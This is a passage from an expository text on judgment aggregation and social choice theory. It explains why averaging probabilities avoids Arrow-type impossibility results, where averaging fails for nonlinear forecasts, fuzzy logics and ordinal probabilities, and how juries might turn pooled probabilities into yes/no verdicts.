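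Averaging meets all the remaining conditions without a dictator if the degree for "x above z" only has to be at least the sum of the degrees for "x above y" and "y above z", minus 1. Coherent probabilities always satisfy this bound, which is equivalent to the limit of 2 on the total for a cycle.

Duddy, Perote-Peña and Piggins (2011), in *Arrow's theorem and max-star transitivity*, studied a large family of such conditions. Each uses a *triangular norm*, a function that combines two degrees much as "and" combines two statements. The degree of "x above z" must be at least the result of combining the degrees of "x above y" and "y above z". They showed that non-dictatorial rules are possible exactly when the norm has a *zero divisor*, meaning that it sometimes combines two degrees strictly between 0 and 1 into 0. The minimum never does this, but the sum minus 1, with negative results replaced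 by 0, combines 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.

Suppose some voters rank the options zxy and all the others rank them yzx. Everyone puts z above x, so the group gives "x above z" degree 0. Only the first camp supports "x above y", and only the second supports "y above z". If the group gave both claims a positive degree, a norm without zero divisors would make "x above z" positive as well. The group must therefore give one of the two claims degree 0, which ignores the camp that supports it. A norm with zero divisors allows a compromise, such as degree 0.5 for each claim.

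Duddy and Piggins (2016) point out in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* that one influential condition matches ordinary reasoning about rankings poorly. The condition requires only that "x above z" have a positive degree whenever "x above y" and "y above z" do. This permits degrees of 1 for the first two comparisons and 0.01 for "x above z", which no probability function could produce. It also forbids the compromise between the two camps, even though that compromise is coherent.

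Duddy and Piggins also note that when voters submit rankings, averaging lets a single dissenter prevent the group from being fully certain that x is above y, but not reduce its degree of certainty to 0. They call this a weak veto and consider it much less objectionable than a full one. Under their version of Arrow's conditions, if there are no zero divisors, anyone with a veto has a full one.

Some models require preferences to be *strongly connected*, meaning that for every pair of options the degree is 1 in at least one direction. The comparisons with degree 1 then form an ordinary ranking, possibly with ties, and the other degrees add detail. *Fuzzy Arrovian theorems when preferences are strongly-connected* (Raventós-Pujol, 2022) proves an Arrow-type impossibility for such preferences, whichever triangular norm defines transitivity. Averaging does not preserve strong connectedness, because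 if two voters rank x and y in opposite orders, the average degree is 1/2 in both directions.

### Probabilities of choosing an option

Other models replace comparisons with the probability of choosing each option. Dietrich and List mention a 1973 model by Michael Intriligator, in which the members and the group give these probabilities. He characterised a version of averaging for it. The propositions "x is chosen", "y is chosen" and "z is chosen" are like those about which horse wins a race. They contain less information than a ranking, because if a voter is certain to choose x, the probabilities don't show whether the voter prefers y to z.

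Pattanaik and Barrett let the choice probabilities vary with the set of available options, and they again get a dictatorship, even though the group answers with probabilities. They assume Luce's choice axiom, which implies that when no choice is certain, the odds of choosing x over y do not depend on what else is available. The odds of x over z are then the odds of x over y multiplied by the odds of y over z.

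Averages need not satisfy this equation.

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Member 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Given the first two averages, Luce's axiom requires a probability of about 0.78 for choosing x over z, but both members put it at 0.80. Suppose the members and the group must all satisfy the axiom, and adding options must never make any of them choose an existing option more often. Pattanaik and Barrett prove that only dictatorships then satisfy both independence and unanimity.

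Their proof relies on members who are certain about some choices. If nobody is ever certain, averaging the log odds satisfies all the conditions without a dictator, because multiplying odds corresponds to adding their logarithms. In the table, this method gives odds of 2 to 1 for each of the first two comparisons and 4 to 1 for the third, which is again a probability of 0.80. The method is undefined when one member is certain to choose x over y and another is certain to choose y over x.

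### What if the group needs one ranking?

A hiring committee has to decide whether to make an offer, and a probability of 2/3 does not settle that. One could therefore object that averaging avoids Arrow's theorem only because it does not produce the collective ranking Arrow asked for. Dietrich and List themselves say that their way of avoiding the theorem may be practical only in special contexts.

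The objection is right that the theorem still applies to any rule whose final result is a ranking. But the probabilities can help the group decide which condition to give up, and show what it loses by doing so. Suppose the averages are 0.60 for "x above y", 0.70 for "y above z" and 0.55 for "z above x". If the group accepts every comparison with a probability above 0.5, it gets a cycle. If it instead chooses the ranking with the highest expected number of correct comparisons, it gets xyz, which has an expected 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.75 correct. This ranking reverses "z above x", the comparison the group was least sure about.

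This method violates independence. If the average for "y above z" fell to 0.52, the best ranking would be zxy. The group would change how it ranks x and z even though nobody had changed their mind about those two options.

In Condorcet's own example, the three voters' rankings tie under this method. Sprumont notes that no way of selecting a single option there treats all voters equally and all options equally, so no better formula can break the tie. The group can still draw lots, and *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) recommends averaging the members' probabilities and choosing at random with the resulting chances. Pattanaik and Peleg's *Distribution of power under stochastic social choice rules* also leads to a randomly chosen dictator, but they decline to call this an impossibility result because a random dictator is not clearly undesirable in the way a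 fixed one is.

A group that wants only the best option faces a further difficulty, because probabilities for pairs may not determine how likely each option is to be the best. Sprumont gives an example in which every pairwise comparison has a probability of 1/2. This happens if half the voters rank the options xyz and half rank them zyx, but also if half rank them xzy and half rank them yzx. Option z is the favourite of half the voters in the first case and of nobody in the second. A committee making a single appointment should therefore also ask its members how likely each candidate is to be the best.

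## An economic forecast and degrees of truth: why numbers alone are not enough

Averaging kept the court, the climate panel and the ranking panel coherent because the average of coherent probability assignments is also coherent. With many other kinds of numerical judgment, including ordinary economic forecasts, averaging coherent judgments can produce an incoherent one.

### A forecast that contradicts itself

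In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who forecast a country's productivity (GDP per worker), employment and GDP. The experts agree that GDP equals productivity times employment.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
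| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but neither the medians nor the averages are. The average forecasts for productivity and employment imply a GDP about 74 billion euros higher than the average GDP forecast.

This gap is the covariance of the experts' estimates. Expert 1 is 13 above the average for productivity and 5 below it for employment, and multiplying these deviations gives −65. The other two experts' products are −144 and −12, and the mean of all three is about −74. The averages would be consistent only if this mean were zero. Here the experts who expect higher productivity also expect fewer workers, so the average GDP forecast is lower than the product of the other two averages. The consistent forecasts form a curved surface,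 and an average of points on a curved surface usually lies off it.

The panel contradicts itself only if it presents its averages as a single scenario. They still make sense as expected values. If the panel gives each expert's scenario a probability of 1/3, it expects a productivity of 103 thousand, 30 million workers and a GDP of 3,016 billion. These figures are consistent because the expected value of a product need not equal the product of the expected values. They resemble the court's row (½, ½, 0), which describes no possible case but is a coherent opinion about which case is the actual one.

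### Which formulas survive averaging?

Claussen and Røisland, two economists at Norway's central bank, had already studied this problem in *Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma* (2005). They consider a group that estimates one or more premises, such as inflationary pressure, and uses a formula that all the members accept to draw a conclusion, such as an interest rate. The group faces a discursive dilemma if aggregating the members' conclusions gives a different result from applying the formula to their aggregated premises.

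When a group averages its members' estimates, a dilemma can never arise if the formula linking the premises to the conclusion is linear. If the formula is not linear, some set of estimates produces a dilemma. Suppose the conclusion is the square of the premise, and three members estimate the premise at −1, 0 and 1. The average premise is 0, so the formula gives a conclusion of 0. But the members' own conclusions are 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3.

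The median also fails here, since the median premise is 0 and the median conclusion is 1. With a single premise, however, the median works whenever the conclusion always rises or always falls with the premise, even if the formula is not linear. With two or more premises, it can fail even when the formula is simple addition. In Claussen and Røisland's example, three members estimate two premises at (2,3), (4,1) and (1,2). The median for each premise is 2, so the medians add up to 4, but the members' own totals are 5, 5 and 3, with a median of 5. A committee that sets its interest rate as a weighted sum of several indicators can therefore safely average its members' estimates, but taking medians may give inconsistent results.

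The two economists point out that any finite set of such estimates can be translated into yes/no judgments, so the impossibility theorems apply to them too. Averaging avoids those theorems because it satisfies independence for each variable but not for each yes/no question about a variable. In the forecast, the average estimate of productivity is above 100 thousand. If expert 1 lowered her estimate from 116 to 105, the average would fall to about 99, even though every expert would still be on the same side of 100. The median, by contrast, is above 100 exactly when a majority of the experts say that productivity is, so it has the same inconsistencies as majority voting.

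Experts may also disagree about the formula for GDP. Dietrich and List represent this with a variable that is 1 if GDP is the product of the other two variables and 2 if it is, say, their sum. An average of 1.5 would correspond to neither formula. They suggest that a group might choose this variable's value by plurality vote and average the others.

### A different average

A non-linear formula rules out ordinary averages, but not every reasonable compromise. The forecasting panel could use geometric means, multiplying the three experts' estimates of each variable and taking the cube root. This gives a productivity of about 102.3 thousand, employment of about 29.4 million and a GDP of about 3,004 billion. The combined GDP will always equal the combined productivity times the combined employment, because the geometric mean of products is the product of the geometric means. The rule is anonymous,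 treats every variable the same way, and adopts any figure on which all the experts agree.

Logarithms explain why it works. The logarithm of GDP is the sum of the logarithms of productivity and employment, so on a logarithmic scale the curved surface becomes a flat plane, which is convex. Taking geometric means amounts to averaging on that scale. Dietrich and List warn that averaging is meaningful only if the choice of scale is not arbitrary. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect what their average means, but averaging earthquake severity on a linear scale gives a different answer from averaging it on a logarithmic one. For the forecast, the formula itself provides a reason to prefer logarithms. (Their general impossibility theorem covers this panel but also requires a condition that both kinds of average violate.)

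In *A quantitative discursive dilemma* (2007), Claussen and Røisland found more generally that a group's ability to respect such a formula while satisfying independence and neutrality depends on the formula's form.

Two formulas that each allow a non-dictatorial rule can, when combined, leave only dictatorial ones. This happens if the panel also has to forecast employment in services and in the rest of the economy, which add up to total employment, and the rule accepts all consistent combinations of forecasts, satisfies independence, and adopts any figure on which all the experts agree.

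As with the climate panel, the sum leads to Cauchy's equation, so the group's employment figure must be a weighted average of the experts' figures. If all the experts forecast the same productivity, each expert's GDP forecast is the same multiple of her employment forecast, so the group must use the same weights for GDP. If they instead all forecast the same employment, the same reasoning shows that the group must also use these weights for productivity.

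Now divide the experts into two camps. One camp, with a total weight of w, forecasts a productivity of 100 and employment of 30. The other forecasts 120 and 25. Everyone forecasts a GDP of 3,000, so the group must too. But the group's productivity and employment figures multiply to

(120 − 20w)(25 + 5w) = 3,000 + 100w(1 − w),

which is 3,000 only if w is 0 or 1. This holds however we divide the experts, so one expert has all the weight. The panel can answer with any positive numbers it likes, yet only a dictatorship satisfies the conditions.

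### Degrees of truth

In many-valued logic, a number between 0 and 1 is a *degree of truth* rather than a probability. Degrees of truth suit vague statements such as "growth is strong" (p) and "prices are stable" (q). A common version of this logic gives "p and q" the smaller of the two degrees, "p or q" the larger, and "not p" 1 minus the degree of p.

Suppose one member of a panel submits (1,0,0) for p, q and "p and q", and another submits (0,1,0). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). As degrees of truth, these numbers break the rule for "and", which requires 0.5 for "p and q", but they are coherent as probabilities. The degrees of truth of p and q completely determine the degree of "p and q", whereas the probability of "p and q" also depends on how p and q are related.

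In the court's tetrahedron, the rows that satisfy the smaller-degree rule form two of the four faces, which meet along the edge from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). Averaging a point inside one of these faces with a point inside the other gives a point inside the solid, which is still coherent but no longer satisfies the rule.

Other aggregation rules may still work. Pauly and van Hees (2006), in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, state their dictatorship theorem for valuations, which assign truth values to the sentences of propositional logic. The theorem covers methods that are local, their word for independent. It needs some further condition to exclude trivial methods, since a method that always returns the same consistent answers, whatever the group's members think, is also local.

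The agenda determines how far this conclusion extends to degrees of truth. On the court's original three propositions and their negations, the panel can give each of p, q and "p and q" the lowest degree that any member gives it. The panel's degree for "p and q" is then always the smaller of its degrees for p and q, so this rule respects the logic. It is a graded version of the court's unanimity rule and meets the same conditions.

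Like that rule, it fails when "p or q" is added to the agenda. In the example, both members give "p or q" degree 1, but the rule gives p and q degree 0 each. No other independent, consensus-preserving rule does much better. If everyone gives q degree 1, each member's degree for "p and q" equals her degree for p, so the group's degrees for these two propositions must also be equal. If everyone gives q degree 0, the same holds for "p or q" and p. The group must therefore combine the members' degrees in the same way for all four propositions.

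Next, let one camp give p degree 1 and q degree 0, and let everyone else do the reverse. All the members give "p and q" degree 0 and "p or q" degree 1, so the group does too. The smaller of its degrees for p and q must then be 0 and the larger must be 1, so the group can't compromise on 0.5 for each and must adopt one camp's degrees. Whenever the members use only 0 and 1, so does the group, and the proof for the court that also ruled on costs shows that Ann is a dictator in all these cases.

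Ann also determines the group's intermediate degrees. Suppose the members give p any degrees, Ann gives q degree 1, and everyone else gives q degree 0. The group follows Ann and gives q degree 1, so its degree for "p and q" equals its degree for p. But everyone except Ann gives "p and q" degree 0, whatever degree they give p. The group's degree for p therefore depends only on Ann's. It could be the square of hers, but if the group must adopt any degree that all its members share, it is exactly hers. With probabilities, the same conditions on the same agenda allow every weighted average of the members' probabilities.

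*Fuzzy Logic Based Judgment Aggregation* (Uhl 2023) also reports mixed results for this logic, Kleene–Zadeh logic. Rules that satisfy a limited form of systematicity give consistent results for certain agendas and profiles. But certain profiles always lead to inconsistency under generalised versions of List and Pettit's conditions.

### When somebody must have a veto

A less strict logic sets a minimum degree for a conclusion instead of an exact one. Duddy and Piggins (2013), in *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, set this minimum with a triangular norm, the kind of function that appeared in the research on fuzzy preferences. If p and q together entail a third proposition, its degree must be at least what the norm gives for the degrees of p and q. Their theorem concerns veto power, which is weaker than dictatorship. I will call a member a *veto-holder* if the group gives degree 0 to every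 proposition to which that member gives 0, whatever the others think.

Their conditions are independence and unanimity. Unanimity means that if all members submit the same set of degrees, the group adopts it. The agenda must be connected by chains of entailments, much as a path-connected agenda is. In the 2009 working-paper version, Duddy and Piggins give the example of an agenda that contains p, q and "p and q" but not their negations. On such agendas, a rule that meets both conditions and has no veto-holder exists if and only if the triangular norm has a zero divisor, which is the same criterion as for fuzzy preferences.

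The reason is also the same. In the two-member example, both members give "p and q" degree 0. Unless two positive degrees can combine into 0 under the norm, the group must therefore give 0 to either p or q, and one member alone has then blocked that proposition. This does not make anyone a dictator. Giving each proposition the lowest degree that any member gives it satisfies both conditions under any triangular norm, and this rule gives every member a veto.

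For norms with a zero divisor, Duddy and Piggins construct a rule without veto-holders. They choose a degree z between 0 and 1 for which combining z with itself under the norm gives 0. The group's degree for each proposition is the median of z, the members' lowest degree and their highest degree.

One such norm is the sum minus 1 from the fuzzy-preference results, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. With this norm, z can be 0.5. The group's degree then differs from 0.5 only when all its members are on the same side of 0.5, which makes the rule safe but not very informative. The court's three uncertain judges gave p degrees from 0.4 to 0.9, q from 0.3 to 0.8, and "p and q" from 0.25 to 0.6, so the rule returns 0.5 for all three propositions.

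On these three propositions, the Łukasiewicz norm imposes exactly the same constraints as coherence does on probabilities. The permitted rows fill the tetrahedron from the court example, so averaging works as well and makes better use of what the judges said.

### More likely than, without numbers

Some experts say that one event is more likely than another but won't put a number on either. Theorists call such judgments *comparative* or *ordinal probabilities*. Suppose three economists consider whether next year's growth will be low, moderate or high. The table shows the probabilities they have in mind, but they report only how they rank the three outcomes.

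| | Low | Moderate | High | Order, most likely first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | low, moderate, high |
| Economist 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | moderate, high, low |
| Economist 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | high, low, moderate |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | all equal |

A majority finds low growth more likely than moderate, moderate more likely than high, and high more likely than low. This is Condorcet's cycle again, with likelihood in place of preference.

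Weymark (1997), in *Aggregating ordinal probabilities on finite sets*, determined what structure the unanimity and independence conditions of social choice theory impose on rules for combining such orderings when the number of possible states is finite. Suppose the group's comparison of two events depends only on the members' comparisons of those two, and the group accepts any strict comparison on which all the members agree. If there are three or more outcomes and members may rank them in any order, Arrow's theorem implies that there is one economist whose strict comparisons of single outcomes the group always adopts.

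Averaging the probabilities avoids the cycle, but it violates independence for comparisons. If economist 1 changed her probabilities to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, her order would stay the same. But the averages would become 0.28 for low growth and 0.35 for moderate growth, so the group would now find moderate growth more likely than low. Averaging takes into account how much more likely one outcome is than another, which the orderings leave out.

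Giving the group a wider choice of orderings doesn't help either. Bruno de Finetti proposed axioms for comparative probability, and every ordering that comes from a probability function satisfies them. But Kraft and colleagues showed in 1959 that with five or more states, some orderings satisfy the axioms but match no probability function (as recounted in Conder and Slinko 2004). Even if the group may return these extra orderings, the argument from Arrow's theorem still applies, since it uses only the order of single outcomes.

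### Is convexity the explanation?

Averaging is guaranteed to give a permitted answer exactly when the permitted answers form a convex set. A set that is not convex contains two answers with a weighted average outside it, and a group whose members hold those two views can end up with that average.

An independent rule can avoid dictatorship even without convexity. The court's yes/no judgments are not convex, but the unanimity rule works for them. The consistent economic forecasts are not convex either, but geometric means work for them. The forecasts do become convex on a logarithmic scale, but the court example still holds because a set of yeses and noes isn't convex on any scale.

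Duddy and Piggins's theorem provides a further test because it shows exactly when veto power arises. The table applies it to p, q and "p and q". The *nilpotent minimum* in the third row is a triangular norm that gives the smaller of two degrees if they sum to more than 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Triangular norm | Combines 0.5 and 0.5 into | Are averages always permitted? | Is there a rule without a veto-holder? |
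|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | no | no |
| Product | 0.25 | no | no |
| Nilpotent minimum | 0 | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | yes | yes |

If averages are always permitted, then (0.5, 0.5, 0) is permitted, so the norm must combine 0.5 and 0.5 into 0. Convexity therefore guarantees a zero divisor on this agenda. But a zero divisor doesn't guarantee convexity, as the nilpotent minimum shows. Averaging the votes from the court's paradox gives (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), but this norm requires at least 2/3 for "p and q". The median rule with z = 0.5 returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which the norm allows.

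Convexity is thus sufficient but not necessary for a non-dictatorial independent rule. With convexity, such a rule exists for every agenda, however its propositions are connected. Without it, whether one exists depends on the particular connections. The forecasting panel, for example, could choose among many geometric means, but adding a single sum to its agenda left only dictatorship.

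## A jury that must return a verdict: turning probabilities back into yes or no

A jury can discuss probabilities, but it must eventually find the defendant liable or not liable. Suppose three jurors hold the three firm opinions that produced the paradox in court. Their average probabilities are 2/3 for p (contract), 2/3 for q (breach) and 1/3 for "p and q" (liability), which are coherent. But if the jury accepts whatever it finds more likely than not, it returns (1,1,0), accepting p and q separately while rejecting "p and q", which is the same contradiction that majority voting produced.

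If the jury raises its threshold and accepts only propositions with a probability above 0.7, it no longer contradicts itself, but it has no verdict either, because p, q and "not both" each have a probability of only 2/3. And a threshold of 0.7 prevents contradictions only because the agenda is so small.

### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg described the general problem in 1961. A lottery has a million tickets, exactly one of which wins, so each ticket loses with a probability of 0.999999. If that is enough for belief, someone who knows the rules believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win.

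Any fixed threshold below 1 leads to inconsistent verdicts in a large enough lottery. For a threshold of 0.95, 21 tickets are enough, because each ticket then has a probability of about 0.952 of losing. For a threshold of 0.99, 101 are enough. The same could happen in a trial. Suppose 21 people had access to a safe, exactly one of them emptied it, and there is no evidence about which. A jury with a threshold of 0.95 would find each of them innocent and also find that one of them did it.

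Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, show how high the threshold must be for a given agenda. Let k be the size of the agenda's largest minimal inconsistent set. A jury that accepts only propositions with a probability above (k − 1)/k never contradicts itself. If k propositions each exceed this threshold, each is false with a probability below 1/k, so the chance that at least one is false is below 1 and they could all be true. For the jury's agenda, k is 3 and the threshold is 2/3, while the case of the safe needs a threshold of 20/21.

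A threshold that keeps the jury's judgments consistent can still stop it from drawing obvious conclusions. Suppose the jury gives a probability of 0.8 to p (there was a contract), 0.8 to q (the defendant broke it) and 0.6 to "p and q" (the defendant is liable). With a threshold of 0.7, it accepts p and accepts q, but it accepts neither that the defendant is liable nor that the defendant is not. Its judgments are not deductively closed, because they leave out a conclusion that follows from p and q.

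One could also tolerate contradictions that arise only among many propositions. A threshold of 0.95 excludes every contradiction among 20 or fewer propositions, whatever the agenda. Dietrich and List consider this a plausible standard for people with limited reasoning ability. It is less attractive for a jury that must announce findings on all 21 suspects.

### Even a dictator needs a method

As with the court, collecting probabilities does not help a group that must answer yes or no, because the voting theorems still apply when every member is certain of everything. Suppose the jury must also rule on costs, which adds "p or q" to the agenda. Then any complete and consistent rule that satisfies independence and consensus preservation must follow one juror, Ann, whenever everyone is certain.

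With votes, Ann's dictatorship at least worked, because her own votes were consistent. Now she may be uncertain, and the jury needs a verdict in that case too. A dictatorship therefore requires a method for turning one person's probabilities into yes/no beliefs. Dietrich and List call this problem *belief binarization* and set four conditions for such a method:

- Universal domain: the method works for every coherent probability assignment.
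- Consistency and completeness: the person's beliefs meet the same standard as a judge's votes.
- Independence: whether the person believes a proposition depends only on the probability of that proposition.
- Certainty preservation: if every proposition has a probability of 0 or 1, the person believes exactly those with probability 1.

According to their theorem, no method satisfies all four conditions on a non-trivial algebra. It also covers many smaller agendas, including the one with "p or q", where three of Ann's possible opinions are enough to prove the result.

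| Ann is | p | q | p and q | p or q | Consistency requires her to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain of q, undecided on p | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | p and "p and q", or neither |
| certain of p, undecided on q | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | q and "p and q", or neither |
| certain that exactly one of p and q holds | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | exactly one of p and q |

Under independence and certainty preservation, Ann must accept anything with probability 1 and reject anything with probability 0. By independence, she must also give p the same answer whenever its probability is 1/2, and likewise for q and for "p and q". The first two rows then require the same answer for p and q, but the third requires different answers. So the jury can't meet these conditions even by letting Ann's probabilities alone decide the verdict.

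Dietrich and List's general proof uses the Arrow-type theorem. Suppose a suitable method existed. Take three voters and calculate what share accepts each proposition. These shares are coherent, so the method can turn them into a complete and consistent judgment set, which gives us a voting rule. The rule is independent, because the share for p depends only on the votes on p. It preserves consensus, because unanimous votes give shares of 0 and 1. It is also anonymous, because the shares do not depend on who cast which vote. But the Arrow-type theorem implies that the rule is a dictatorship, which is not anonymous. With three voters no share is 1/2, so the impossibility does not depend on ties.

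In this comparison, possible states of the world are the voters, and a proposition's probability is its share of the vote. But the probabilities on the agenda contain less information than a full record of votes, so one can't derive the Arrow-type theorem from the theorem about beliefs.

Giving up certainty preservation would not help, because on any finite non-trivial algebra the other three conditions allow only methods that return the same beliefs whatever the probabilities are. One could instead apply the method only to probability assignments that don't cause the problem, but Dietrich and List find this restriction hard to justify except as a way to avoid the problem.

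### Beliefs that the probabilities do not determine

Perhaps probabilities alone do not determine beliefs. Two people with the same probabilities might reasonably believe different things, for example because one has more to lose from an error. Dietrich and List (2019), in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs*, drop the assumption that beliefs are a function of probabilities. They prove that the impossibility remains as long as the belief in each proposition depends only on that proposition's probability, a condition they call locality.

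The last row of Ann's table shows why the extra freedom does not help. Suppose Ann may accept or reject any proposition she gives probability 1/2. If she decides on p and q separately, she may accept both or reject both, even though she is certain that exactly one is true. To avoid this, she has to consider them together. Dietrich and List conclude that any non-trivial relation between probabilities and beliefs must be holistic in this way.

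### Which rules are left for the jury?

In *Aggregating individual credences into collective binary beliefs*, Wang (2024) studied groups that form yes/no beliefs from their members' probabilities. Its theorems assume that the agenda is a non-trivial algebra. In *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, Minkyung Wang and Chisu Kim then determined exactly which agendas lead to the same results. All the results in the table assume universal domain, independence and consensus preservation. They also assume that the group never accepts a proposition that all its members are certain is false.

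| Further requirements | Only rules left | Exact condition on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure | Oligarchies: the group accepts what every member of some fixed subgroup is certain of | Path-connected and even-number-negatable (for three or more members) |
| Deductive closure and anonymity | The group accepts what all its members are certain of | *Negation-connected*: a chain of conditional entailments leads from each proposition to its negation |
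| Completeness and consistency | None | *Blocked*: for at least one proposition, such chains lead to its negation and back |

The jury's original agenda is not blocked, because a chain leads from p to "not p" but none leads back. A complete and consistent rule therefore exists, namely a stricter version of the court's unanimity rule. The jury accepts each of p, q and "p and q" only if every juror is certain of it, and otherwise accepts its negation.

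However, it is absurd as a standard of proof. If one juror gives p a probability of 0.999 and the rest are certain of it, the jury finds that there was no contract. Lowering the threshold to 0.99 for all three propositions brings the contradiction back, since p and q can each have a probability of 0.99 while "p and q" has only 0.98. Once the jury also has to rule on costs, the agenda is blocked and no rule is available.

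Three judges voting on p, q and "p if and only if q" could use the odd-number rule, but probabilities also rule out this escape. Suppose every juror gives p and the biconditional a probability of 1/2 each. If all the jurors are certain that q is true, p and the biconditional are either both true or both false, so the jury must accept both or neither. If they are all certain that q is false, exactly one of the two is true, so the jury must accept exactly one. But a rule that satisfies independence must give the same answers on p and the biconditional in both cases. Letting jurors state probabilities can therefore make a consistent rule harder to find when the verdict has to be yes or no.

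### A theorem that seems to rule out averaging

In *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, Magdalena Ivanovska and Marija Slavkovik state a theorem that a rule for combining probabilistic judgments satisfies unanimity, rationality and systematicity if and only if it is dictatorial. This appears to contradict the results on linear pooling, because the equal-weight average is systematic, preserves consensus and always gives a coherent result, but has no dictator.

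Ivanovska and Slavkovik's definition of "rationality" resolves the conflict, because it requires the rule to return a complete and consistent set of yes/no judgments. The average (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) is not such a set, so the theorem does not apply to averaging. They contrast the final decision they want with the "probabilistic consensus" of opinion pooling, and one of their methods uses averages as an intermediate step.

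In their main example, a traveller consults six websites about a hotel. She counts the hotel as recommended if and only if it is well located and good value, and she considers it good value if it is cheap or offers a unique experience. Suppose she accepts any claim to which at least three of the websites assign a probability of at least 60 percent. She then accepts that the hotel is well located and cheap, but also that it is not recommended.

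Even for yes/no results, the theorem needs two corrections. When jurors are certain of everything, it needs a condition on the agenda, because a majority vote by three such jurors on a single question satisfies all three requirements and has no dictator. When jurors may be uncertain, not even a dictatorship satisfies the requirements. If every juror gives p a probability of 1/2, they all give "not p" 1/2 as well, so systematicity requires the jury to accept both or reject both. Wang and Kim note that this impossibility arises even on an agenda with one proposition and its negation. The theorem's conclusion should therefore be that no rule satisfies the requirements, which is a stronger result than dictatorship but still does not affect averaging.

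### Dropping independence is not always enough

Nearly all these results assume independence, so the natural response is to let the jury consider all the propositions at once. Douven and Romeijn (2007), in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that this does not help if the rule is *structural*, meaning that it depends only on formal features, such as logical relations and numbers of supporters, and not on what the propositions are about. A structural rule can be very complicated. For example, it may accept whatever a majority supports unless other majorities together undermine it. Their result concerns yes/no votes and builds on a generalisation of the lottery paradox that Douven had worked out with Timothy Williamson.

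The three jurors from the paradox illustrate the argument. Suppose the agenda contains every proposition built from p and q with "not", "and" and "or". Jurors 1 and 2 support p, jurors 1 and 3 support q, and jurors 2 and 3 support "exactly one of p and q holds". These three propositions have the same formal position, because swapping the jurors turns any of them into any other. A structural rule that accepts p must accept all three, which is inconsistent. If it accepts a proposition that only one juror supports, such as "p and q", it must also accept "only p holds", which contradicts "p and q". The jury can therefore accept only what all the jurors accept.

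Douven and Romeijn prove this for any group in which no two members hold the same opinions, provided the agenda is rich enough. The result also holds if the group consists of equally large parties that differ in this way. Most such theorems require universal domain, but theirs needs only a single profile of this kind. A rule can still escape the theorem by using the content of the propositions or the order in which the group considers them. A court does this when it treats contract and breach as the grounds for liability.

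### Suspending judgment

A jury could give up completeness, since it does not have to answer every question, but Dietrich and List show that this achieves little for a single set of probabilities. If beliefs need only be consistent and deductively closed, the only method that satisfies the other conditions on a non-trivial algebra is to believe only what has probability 1.

To see why, suppose a probability of 0.99 were enough for belief. The conjunction of two propositions that each have a probability of 0.99 can have a probability of only 0.98, and deductive closure requires believing it. On an algebra, the conditions also imply the same standard for every contingent proposition, so 0.98 must be enough for any of them. Repeating the step gives 0.96, 0.92, 0.84, 0.68 and finally 0.36. But two mutually exclusive propositions can each have a probability of 0.36, so the person would have to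 believe both. Wang and Kim use a version of this step in which a list of jurors' probabilities replaces the single number.

A jury that accepts only certainties would hardly ever find anyone liable. A civil case can still be decided, because the burden of proof means that the claimant loses if the jury does not accept the claim. But the claimant's loss does not mean that the jury has found the claim false.

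### Deciding the premises first

The jury could apply a threshold of one half only to p and q and deduce the rest. It then accepts that there was a contract and a breach and finds the defendant liable, although it gives liability a probability of only 1/3. In a more extreme example from Dietrich and List, three premises each have a probability of 2/3 and their conjunction has a probability of 0, so the group would accept a conjunction it is certain is false.

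The result also depends on the order in which the jury decides the questions. If it begins with liability, it accepts "not both", which has a probability of 2/3. If it then accepts p, it must reject q, and the verdict is (1,0,0). If it accepts q next instead, it must reject p, and the verdict is (0,1,0). The law gives a reason to start with contract and breach, but many groups have no such reason to prefer one order.

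Gilbert Harman proposed a more careful version for individual beliefs, in which a person updates her probabilities after accepting each proposition. With 100 lottery tickets and a threshold of 0.9, she would conclude that one ticket after another would lose, until ten were left. Each of those would then have a probability of exactly 0.9 of losing, which is not above the threshold. She avoids the contradiction, but only the order in which she considers the tickets determines which ten she still regards as possible winners. Douven argues in *The Sequential Lottery Paradox* that such updating leads to a new paradox if one also holds that high probability is enough for rational acceptance.

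### Choosing a whole verdict at once

The jury could also compare complete verdicts. The *Hamming rule* chooses the consistent row with the smallest total difference from the probabilities. This total is also the expected number of wrong answers. For rankings, this is the method that maximised the expected number of correct comparisons.

For (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), the three jurors' own rows tie, with 4/3 expected errors each. There is a definite result if the jurors are instead the court's three uncertain judges, with half the weight on the first. The pooled row is then (0.725, 0.625, 0.45). The row (1,1,1) has 1.2 expected errors, and its closest rival, (1,0,0), has 1.35. The jury would find the defendant liable even though it considers liability less likely than not, because it counts errors about contract and breach as heavily as errors about liability. If an error about liability counts three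 times as much, the totals are 2.3 for (1,1,1) and 2.25 for (1,0,0), and the verdict changes to (1,0,0), so the jury has to decide how serious each error is.

Hannes Leitgeb's approach adjusts the threshold to the probabilities. The jury looks for a *stable* proposition, one that would remain more likely than not after the jury learned anything compatible with it. It then uses that proposition's probability as the threshold for all the others, which guarantees that its beliefs are consistent and deductively closed.

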